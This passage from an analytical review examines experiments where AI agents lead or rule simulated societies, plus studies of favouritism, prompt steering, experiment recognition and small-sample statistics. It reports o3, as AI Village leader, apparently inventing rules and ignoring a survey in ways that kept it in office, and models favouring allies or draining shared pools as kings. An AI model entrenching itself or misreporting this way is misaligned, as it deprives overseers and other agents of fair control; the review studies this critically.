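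Binksmith doubts that o3 intended any of it. He said the model often made things up, especially things that sounded businesslike, and may have done so here. The village's agents also invented a list of 93 email contacts for the same event, which helped nobody. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, thought a made-up rule could be random but found it suspicious that o3 didn't check the survey.

Two incidents are too few to show whether o3 invented rules to protect its position or simply hallucinated them. If its inventions were equally likely to help or hurt its position, both would help it a quarter of the time. A good test would restart the village many times from the morning of the vote, with o3 as the leader in half the runs and as a neutral vote counter in the other half. Hallucination would be the better explanation if o3 invented rules equally often in both roles, but if it did so mainly when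 its own position was at stake, it would be hard to call them random errors.

The intent matters less for the other agents, who would have been left with the same leader either way. The survey result became known only because Sonnet looked at the responses.

### Two quieter leaders

Later leaders in the village did less to stay in office. In January 2026, the agents elected a leader to choose the week's project. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* includes Claude Sonnet 4.5's account of that week, with a warning that it may contain errors. Three candidates tied with nine approvals each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff seven votes to one.

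DeepSeek used its power to have the group build an interactive fiction game. The next day the village's banner still had an instruction to elect a leader, but another agent, GPT-5.1, ruled that the term lasted a week. DeepSeek therefore didn't face a vote that day, though it hadn't tried to avoid one. Three days later it won a confirmatory election 9–0, with its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also voting for it. It chose a shared knowledge base as the next project. There are no punishments or favours in the account, though a leader who can only pick a project has few ways to hand out either.

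In May 2026, AI Digest asked five agents to create a leader by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further. According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the agents first tried a model that was too small to operate the village's tools, then trained a copy of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 22 selected examples. GPT-5.5 had described the ideal leader as little more than a tool for delegating work.

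For a week in June, this leader directed four agents in building a dashboard of village statistics, giving orders such as "NO pausing, NO searching, NO standing by". Much of this manner, which may sound tyrannical, was assigned. The examples taught it to be decisive, and the kickoff message, published in AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026), told it to keep its team taking actions and to watch for agents that drifted into waiting.

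The other four could replace the leader by a unanimous vote, but they never called one. Unanimity is hard to reach. If each of them independently had an 80% chance of wanting a change, all four would agree only 41% of the time. One of the four was also the ordinary Kimi K2.6, the model the leader was made from. But the rule probably didn't block a change, since the followers praised the leader until the end. The leader stayed because nobody objected, so this wasn't entrenchment. The blog suggests that the leader drove the others too fast for them to reflect, and that the agents tend to seek consensus anyway.

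### The chef's friends

The simplest experiment on favouritism comes from *Project Sid*. Altera placed a chef among four hungry characters, some fond of him and some hostile, and told him to give a limited supply of bread, salmon and chicken to the hungry. In six repetitions, he gave more food to the characters he felt valued him most. All four were hungry, so the instruction gave him no reason to prefer his admirers.

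Altera presents this as a success, because the chef read other agents' feelings correctly and acted on them. The same behaviour could equally be that of an official who feeds supporters first. The chef's architecture made it likely. Altera's designers can make an agent highly sociable by always passing its social module's inferences to its decision-making module, and a chef that constantly receives information about who likes him will probably take it into account.

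The friendly characters may also have received more because they behaved differently. All four could move and talk freely, so a friendly one might have stood closer to the chef or asked more often. Altera doesn't report swapping which characters liked the chef. It also doesn't report running him without his social module, as it did in a related experiment on reading emotions. Either control would help show whether he favoured characters who liked him or just served whoever asked.

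### What makes agents favour their own group

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports a larger and better controlled test, with about 4,400 small societies run on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the core version, eight agents belong to two groups with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent splits ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions that differ in one respect, such as whether it can see the group labels or remember the earlier rounds.

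The favouritism score is the number of points an agent gives to its own group's candidate minus the number it gives to the other, so a split of eight and two scores 6. With no shared history and no option to keep points, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 6.2 based only on the group label. The average fell to 1.8 when it could keep points for itself. Ten rounds of shared history raised the score by 3.8 when the agent could keep points, compared with 0.4 when it could not.

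Chen regards the label's large effect as mostly an artefact of costless giving. I think that is right for ordinary agents, but a leader who distributes public money is in much the same position as the agents who couldn't keep anything, because generosity to a friend costs it nothing. Chen's costless version may therefore be the closer match to patronage, but its results are also more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Removing the sentence "you receive nothing either way" reduced the share of splits that gave one side everything from more than half to a quarter.

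To find out how history produces favouritism, Chen replaced the real rounds with scripted ones. When the agents had seen everyone split points evenly, favouritism scores were between 0 and 1.6 for all the models. When they had seen their own group favour the other side, all the models did the same, and their scores turned negative. The agents seem to copy the behaviour they see and to have no fixed loyalty to their group. The same model may therefore rule fairly or corruptly, depending on the habits of the society it inherits.

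The newest models did not start favouring their own group unprompted. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during live play, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also showed almost no favouritism. But after reading a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra scored 5.6 and Sonnet 5.7. Opus scored only 0.8, though it copied generosity towards the other group. So an even split in live play is weak evidence that Astra or Sonnet would stay impartial among agents that already favour their own group.

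In another script, a member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and a member of the other group had been generous. Eleven of the fifteen models favoured the generous outsider, GPT-5.6 Terra by 8.9 points out of ten, while the four smallest OpenAI models still favoured the groupmate. Altera's chef behaved much like the eleven. Past generosity is a more likely basis for patronage than group membership, since a leader's allies are usually those who have done something for it.

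Handouts also changed how agents treated the giver. On Terra, agents gave nothing to a group member who had won a tournament by cheating, but gave 5.6 points if the cheater had shared the prize with the group. A leader could presumably regain goodwill in the same way, though sharing the prize didn't improve how agents treated the rest of the winner's group.

Chen's main comparison had only eight societies for each model and condition, and rewording the prompt removed the effect of history on some of the smaller models. The results show that models favour friends when they have something to give. But no agent held power over the others, so the results do not show how often a ruler would favour friends at its subjects' expense.

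The closest example involving a ruler comes from a single run of the Princeton tax simulation, in which two workers kept electing each other as planner. Researchers who simulate party politics could look for rewards in coalition deals. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a study of bargaining between simulated parties, criticizes an earlier system for examining only the final agreement without tracking which party secured which clause. Those details would show what a leading party gives its partners in return for their support.

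### Voters who follow the label

Leaders can only favour allies if the group has factions, and agents may form factions even when they have no reason to. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents elect a leader. The agents ran on up to five families of open models, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. The group succeeded if one candidate got at least three quarters of the votes. The winner received nothing and no agent had a persona, so no agent gained by backing a candidate from its own model family.

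When the agents could see which family each of them belonged to, they split into groups by family. Del Giudice and colleagues mapped who adopted whose vote, used an algorithm to sort the agents into clusters, and scored how well the clusters matched the families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The score was between 0.24 and 0.53 with the family labels visible and at most 0.08 without them. When the researchers gave agents false family labels, the clusters followed the false labels. Each result comes from 50 runs.

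These factions made it harder to choose a leader. In a group of nine with three agents from each family, a candidate needs seven votes. Two families have only six, so a winner needs support from all three, and a single united family can block any candidate. Across the cooperative tasks, groups with visible labels succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for groups without them.

Most simulations with a leader run every agent on the same model, so factions of this kind could not have formed in them. AI Village mixes models, and its agents are named after their models. In the January election, though, they chose DeepSeek-V3.2 over candidates from the Claude and Gemini families, both of which had several members in the village.

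## How far can these reports be trusted?

A simulated king might empty the shared pool because of a tendency in the model, because the prompt encouraged it, because the model recognized a famous experiment, or by chance. Most experiments with leader agents lack the controls to tell these explanations apart. But researchers have tested several of them in other simulated societies, and their results help show which findings about rulers are reliable.

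### An audit of 576 simulations

In November 2026, the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), reported that AI models can often guess the purpose of a social simulation from its instructions, and that about half of the prompts contain constraints that may decide the result in advance. The figures come from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper by researchers at several universities, in a version dated 11 September 2026. PIMMUR stands for six requirements that they think a simulation should meet before anyone treats it as evidence about human society:

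- **Profile.** Agents differ in background, outlook or role.
- **Interaction.** Agents respond to each other, and not to a summary written by the experimenter.
- **Memory.** Agents carry what they have learned from one round to the next.
- **Minimal control.** The prompt does not tell agents to produce the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness.** Agents cannot work out what the experiment is testing.
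- **Realism.** Researchers compare the results with data on real people, and not only with a theoretical model.

The researchers registered their plan in advance and searched four databases for papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. Three language models screened the 2,575 records by majority vote. Two people checked a sample of 100, and the models' decision matched theirs on 97. The remaining 350 papers contained 576 distinct simulations, and only 14 of these met all six requirements.

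The audit covers the same kind of work as the ruler experiments. The researchers' pilot review of 39 papers included both Smallville and the fishery simulation by Piatti and colleagues. The researchers also give a Hobbesian social contract as one of their examples of simulated institutions.

### Do agents recognize the game?

To measure recognition, the researchers gave six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from each simulation. They asked each model what the user was studying and whether the experiment replicated a known one. Other model calls judged 65.2% of the answers correct. Huxiu describes this correctly in the body of its article, but its summary misreports the figure as 65.2% of models. The figure for simulations is 62.3%, the share that failed the researchers' test because at least three of the six models recognized them.

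The rates vary widely between kinds of simulation. The last two columns of the table give the share of the models' verdicts, averaged over all six models.

| Kind of simulation | Simulations | Purpose recognized | Prompt judged to steer agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods and common-pool resources | 28 | 91% | 43% |
| Norms, institutions and culture | 27 | 63% | 49% |
| Group deliberation and collective choice | 22 | 44% | 43% |
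| Open-ended agent societies | 10 | 25% | 56% |
| All simulations | 576 | 65% | 51% |

Many papers omit part of their prompts, so some rates are calculated from fewer simulations than the table lists. The percentages for common-pool resources are consistent with a total of 19 simulations, and those for open-ended societies with a total of eight.

Models recognized shared-resource games almost every time, which could distort the results of SovSim, AgentElect and GovSim. A model that recognizes the tragedy of the commons may act out what it has read about it, whether that is Hardin's pessimism or Ostrom's evidence against it. Recognition may have made SovSim's equal citizens more careful than they would be in an unfamiliar task, which would exaggerate the damage done by a king. It may also have made the kings greedier, because the standard prediction is that a selfish king in a single round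 takes everything.

The 65.2% probably overstates how often agents recognize an experiment while taking part in it, because the researchers asked the models to look for one. But agents sometimes notice without being asked. In one of the simulations the researchers reran, three agents had to decide who was a friend or an enemy. When the prompt spelled out all the relationships, agents cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance by name in their reasoning and often behaved as it predicts.

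Newer models may make the problem worse. In the pilot review, older models such as GPT-4o recognized 50.8% of the experiments, and the researchers conclude from the higher rate among newer models that more capable models are less suitable for this kind of research. But the two rates come from different sets of papers, which may explain part of the increase.

The researchers exempt studies that examine only how a group of AI agents behaves, without drawing conclusions about people. Borah's warning about dominant agents is largely of this kind. The exemption makes sense for the realism requirement, since a study of AI agents doesn't need human data. But recognition is still a problem if such a study is meant to predict what agents would do with a real budget, because agents that recognize a simulation as a textbook game might treat a real budget differently.

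### How much did the prompts decide?

The researchers used the same six models to check whether each prompt contained instructions that pushed agents towards the result the study was looking for. The models flagged such instructions in 50.6% of cases. The researchers write in the abstract that these prompts "pre-determined the outcome", and Huxiu writes that they may have done so. Both claims go further than the test, which checked only whether the wording could steer an agent.

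The models behind the average also differed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra objected to 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash to 27%. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The six models averaged 0.49, and Gemini scored 0.24. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate.

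The test may be too lenient for ruler experiments, because its instructions told the models to accept personas, and in several of these experiments the persona supplies the motive, as with Srinivasan and Patapati's legislators. The PIMMUR researchers write that whether a persona biases a study depends on the question. Selfish characters are fine in a study of how selfish people behave, but they bias a study of how people behave in general. By that standard, AgentElect's assigned characters are legitimate for finding out whom voters choose, but not what a model does once in office.

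Under the researchers' stricter definition, an instruction steers the agents if the simulation would run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. Dai and colleagues' robbery prompt includes a sentence saying when conceding becomes the right choice. It seems to meet this definition, because the simulation would still work without that sentence but agents might never submit. Their rules also allow only one lasting outcome, a separate problem that rewording the prompt would not fix.

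The facts in a prompt can also influence agents. Rehm's control ballot, which had no notes about duty or self-preservation, states that the lake can provide at most 364 fish over the twelve rounds, while five agents need 420. It adds that four agents need 336 "and are feasible; five are not". The arithmetic is correct, since the group can take 28 fish in each of eleven rounds and all 56 in the last, but agents in the full game had to work this out themselves. Agents accepted their own removal on 34% of the control ballots, after reading this explanation of why one of them had to be removed.

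The ballot also includes a question about whether the voter sees "any morally relevant cost", even if it votes yes. Almost any removal has some moral cost, so it isn't surprising that agents reported one more than 90% of the time. Rehm would have learned more by asking how serious the cost was.

### Five experiments, run again

The PIMMUR researchers then reproduced five simulations that had complete public code, were claimed to resemble human behaviour, and broke the rule on minimal control or unawareness.

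| Simulation | Main change | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news among 30 agents | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% believed the news at the end | 33% believed it |
| Friends and enemies among three agents | Agents infer relationships from conversation | 61% of outcomes fit the theory of balance | 34% fit it |
| A message passed along 15 agents | No instruction to be as accurate as possible | The meaning changed slowly | It changed faster |
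| Pressure from a majority | Agents hear their peers argue instead of reading a tally | Agents often switched answers | They switched less |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents meet instead of reading popularity counts | A few agents had far more friends than the rest | The pattern remained |

The researchers' figures mostly show that group effects weakened in the reruns, although Huxiu repeats their claim that the effects often vanished or reversed. Without the instruction, a third of the agents still believed the fake news, but nearly every group completely disbelieved the false scientific claims within five rounds. The friendship network kept its pattern. The simulations ran on older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and the researchers chose these simulations partly for their design faults, so the results don't show how many of the 576 would fail.

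The fake-news rerun is the most relevant to leader agents because it shows how a single sentence can affect a group. In the original version, agents repeated the instruction about confirmation bias in their reasoning and endorsed the story. Without that instruction, they asked for independent verification. When the researchers reworded both versions of the prompt without changing their meaning, the gap between them was still 16 points, down from 23. Most ruler experiments repeat the same prompt, which measures randomness in the model's replies but not sensitivity to wording.

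### Larger groups

Most of the ruler experiments use four to ten agents, and few vary the number. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups from two agents to tens of thousands. In their naming game, two agents meet at random and each chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his", without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Neither word is worth more, so a group without bias should settle on each about half the time.

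Flint and colleagues compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word the group settled on over 1,000 runs. Interaction changed the outcome in three ways. Some groups amplified a preference that the agents already had, some developed a preference when the agents had none, and others settled on the word that their members had initially disfavoured.

A simplified example shows the amplification. Suppose each agent has a 55% chance of choosing word A first, and the group adopts whichever word gets more first choices. A wins about 57% of the time with three agents and about 84% of the time with 101, because chance is less likely to outweigh the small preference in a larger group.

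Counting first choices can't explain the other two effects, which depend on how a model reacts to its memories. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet the share of runs that settled on "African" grew with the group:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Extrapolating from a pair of agents would therefore predict the wrong preference for larger groups. The group size above which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In two cases, large Llama groups stopped reaching agreement.

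To simulate such large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory an agent could have. The simulated agents then chose words using these probabilities instead of calling the model at every step. Each meeting has four possible results, since each of the two agents says one of two words, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers also ran groups directly on the models, and the results agreed closely.

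For very large groups, they described the dynamics with an equation. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, then:

rate of change of *x*ₖ = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term covers agents that lose memory *k* in a new meeting. The second adds up all the meetings that could give an agent memory *k*. An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* in proportion to the shares of both, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first agent then has memory *k*. The shares stop changing when everyone remembers only the same word, so there is one such state for each of the two words. For most models and word pairs, either only one of these states is stable, or both are stable but a group starting with empty memories drifts towards one in particular. A few chance meetings can push a small group towards the other.

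This is evidence against assuming that results from five fishers apply to 500. Its implications for power are less clear, because all agents in the naming game have equal power and benefit from agreeing. A ruler may even reduce the effect of group size, because when one agent decides for everyone, its bias affects the decision directly, without the group amplifying or overturning it. Flint and colleagues argue only that researchers can no longer assume that group size has a negligible effect on cooperation, deception or collusion.

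The ruler experiments offer little direct evidence on the effect of group size. Dai and colleagues found similar behaviour with 5, 9 and 15 agents. AgentElect has groups of 8 and 20, but both groups fish the same lake, so a worse result in the larger group could come from scarcity rather than from the number of agents.

A group can also contain fewer independent opinions than agents. Huxiu's article mainly covers a temporary community in California where 239 residents each brought an AI agent, and the agents shared a public forum. In one discussion, two replies appeared to come from different agents, but the records showed that both came from the same account. Ten agents running on the same model are more separate, since each has its own memory and job, but they share any biases the model has.

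### What four or five runs can show

Borah ran each game five times per model, and Altera ran each version of its tax experiment four times. Suppose a pool collapses in all five runs. If its true chance of surviving is *p*, the probability of five collapses in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵. This falls to 5% when:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

So no survivals in five runs is compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 45%, at 95% confidence in a one-sided test. The same formula gives the limits for other numbers of runs:

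| Runs, all of them collapses | Highest plausible survival rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |

A pool with a true survival rate of 55% would survive all five runs only about 5% of the time, so a pool that does so probably has a higher rate. GPT-4o's kingdom survived all five runs and GPT-5's survived none, so the difference between them is probably real. If chance alone decided which five of the ten runs survived, all five would be GPT-4o's only once in 252 times.

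Smaller gaps are much less certain. With o3, the pool survived all five runs among citizens and two of five under a king. If the type of game made no difference, there would still be an 8% chance that all three collapses fell in the king's runs. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from five survivals to three, the chance is 22%. Borah's general result is better supported than these comparisons, because no model did better under a king and seven lost the pool in every run. The evidence for the exact ranking of the models is much weaker.

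The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Gemma's five kingdoms were practically identical, so its limit rises from 45% towards 95%.

Measuring a moderate effect takes many runs. Suppose one kind of government keeps a lake alive in 80% of games and another in 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 80 runs of each. AgentElect's 640 games are enough for its pooled comparisons, but ten games per kind of leader are too few to compare one kind with another.

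Emergence World provides the weakest evidence of how often an event would happen, because the company published only one run of each town. An event seen in that run might happen in as few as 5% of runs. The company says its other runs were broadly similar. That supports Gemini's crime rate but not Mira's vote, which may have happened only once.

### The king's character or the king's part?

When a king played by GPT-4o mini takes nearly all the money in the pool, the result could reflect a tendency of the model, the role the prompt asked it to play, or its skill at the game.

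The evidence that models have tendencies of their own comes from comparing them under the same conditions. Borah gives every king the same rules and prompts and no personality, so the large differences between the kingdoms must come from the models. Replacing the word "king" with a neutral label changed nothing for the two models tested. In Emergence World, likewise, the same ten characters committed no crimes when Claude played them and 683 when Gemini did.

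But a tendency should show up in more than one situation, and there is little evidence of that. GPT-4o's king was restrained for eleven months and took most of the pool in the twelfth. A short note moved agents from almost never accepting their own removal to almost always accepting it. In Flint and colleagues' experiments, groups sometimes settled on a word that their members had disfavoured at the start. Describing a model's character as a ruler would require finding the same conduct under different prompts, in different games and among different subjects.

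The second reading starts from the fact that a language model continues text. A prompt about a king with a sovereign right to the pool may lead it to write what a king in a story would do. The agents that repeated the instruction about confirmation bias behaved in this way. Flint and colleagues used the effect deliberately, prompting the model to act as an outside observer and predict what "Player 1" will choose, because this was less likely to trigger its safety training. Their results are therefore, strictly speaking, predictions about a player. A king's withdrawal could likewise be the model's guess about what kings do.

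This explains the experiments with detailed personas well. It is less convincing for SovSim. Models trained on many of the same stories would presumably portray kings in similar ways, but GPT-4o's king took about a fifth of what its peasants left in the first month, while Gemma's took everything. Some models may play a tyrant more readily than others, but that is itself a tendency of the model.

The kings that emptied the pool at once also lost most of a year's income by doing so, which suggests that they lacked skill. Skill also mattered in the Princeton tax simulation, where GPT-4o reached a higher share of the best attainable welfare than a small Llama model did. If lack of skill is the explanation, seizing the pool early is more a mistake than an act of tyranny, and better models would stop doing it.

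There is evidence against this as well. The models could find the sustainable plan when Borah's test questions pointed to it. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4o, but its kingdoms did much worse. GPT-5's peasants were part of the cause, though.

The three readings can all be partly right, and the balance differs between experiments. In AgentElect and Democracy-in-Silico, the assigned role explains most of what the leaders did. In SovSim's early months, poor planning explains many of the seizures. The final month is the best evidence of selfishness in a model, because taking the money then is not a planning mistake. But the prompt measures success only by the king's own payoff for the month, so a model trying to do well by that standard would also take the money.

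The best remedy depends on the cause. If the prompt causes the tyrannical behavior, its designers can rewrite it. If the problem is poor planning, a more capable model may help, though it could also find cleverer ways to take money. If the model itself tends toward tyranny, SovSim's cap on withdrawals is the safer choice, because it limits the damage whatever the cause.

### Which models, and who published the results

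The table lists the main experiments in which an agent ruled, led or made law. The last column names some, but not necessarily all, of the material the researchers have made public.

| Experiment | Published by | Models | Runs | Public material includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sid, tax experiment | Altera, a company | Models available in 2024 | 4 per condition | Sample prompts |
| Artificial Leviathan | Dai and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 4, then 3 per variation | Prompts |
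| LLM Economist, elections | Karten and colleagues, Princeton | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of each size | Sample reasoning |
| SovSim | Borah | Eleven, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 per model and game | Prompts and extracts from reasoning |
| AgentElect | Faulkner and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 per kind of leader | Agendas and discussions |
| GovSim-SelfGovern | Rehm | Eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini | 40 per condition, 5 per model | Full ballot prompts |
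| Emergence World | Emergence AI, a company | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 published per town | Report and technical paper |
| Democracy-in-Silico | Srinivasan and Patapati | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o | 1 per combination in the published settings | Settings, profiles and transcripts |
| AI Village | AI Digest | Models from several companies, and a fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 | 1 continuous project | Timeline and agents' accounts |

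No model named in the table was released after May 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have played Chen's point-splitting games, but no agent ruled the others in those games. Newer models would not necessarily rule better or worse. Without a leader, recent models manage a shared lake better than 2024 models did, but they also seem better at recognizing experiments, and Astra readily copied favouritism after seeing others practise it. Results from GPT-3.5-turbo are very weak evidence of how a 2026 model would behave as a sovereign.

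Who published a report affects what outsiders can check. Altera and Emergence AI are companies that benefit from attention to their agents, and both chose which runs and episodes to describe. Their counts may still be right, but nobody outside Emergence AI can compare the published towns with the unpublished ones. Borah and Rehm each published alone, so readers have to rely more on the prompts and data they released. Faulkner and colleagues' paper is a preprint dated April 2026.

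Openness varies among academic papers too. The PIMMUR researchers excluded papers that gave neither prompts nor a link to code. Among the rest, some links led to empty repositories and some prompts were incomplete. They could reproduce five simulations only because the original teams had released everything needed. Flint and colleagues have made their code public. GovSim has had the most outside checking of the environments related to ruler experiments, because other teams have rerun it and built on it, but its original version has no ruler.

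Second-hand accounts add errors, but they sometimes help to settle a question. Huxiu, unlike Malwarebytes, places Mira's vote in the mixed town. It adds that the proposal was to remove both Flora and Mira, and that it passed four to one, with Mira in favour and Flora against. If five residents were left, the 70% rule required four votes, so Mira's was decisive, as Emergence AI reported. Removing two would leave three, the number of agents the company says were still alive in the mixed town at the end.
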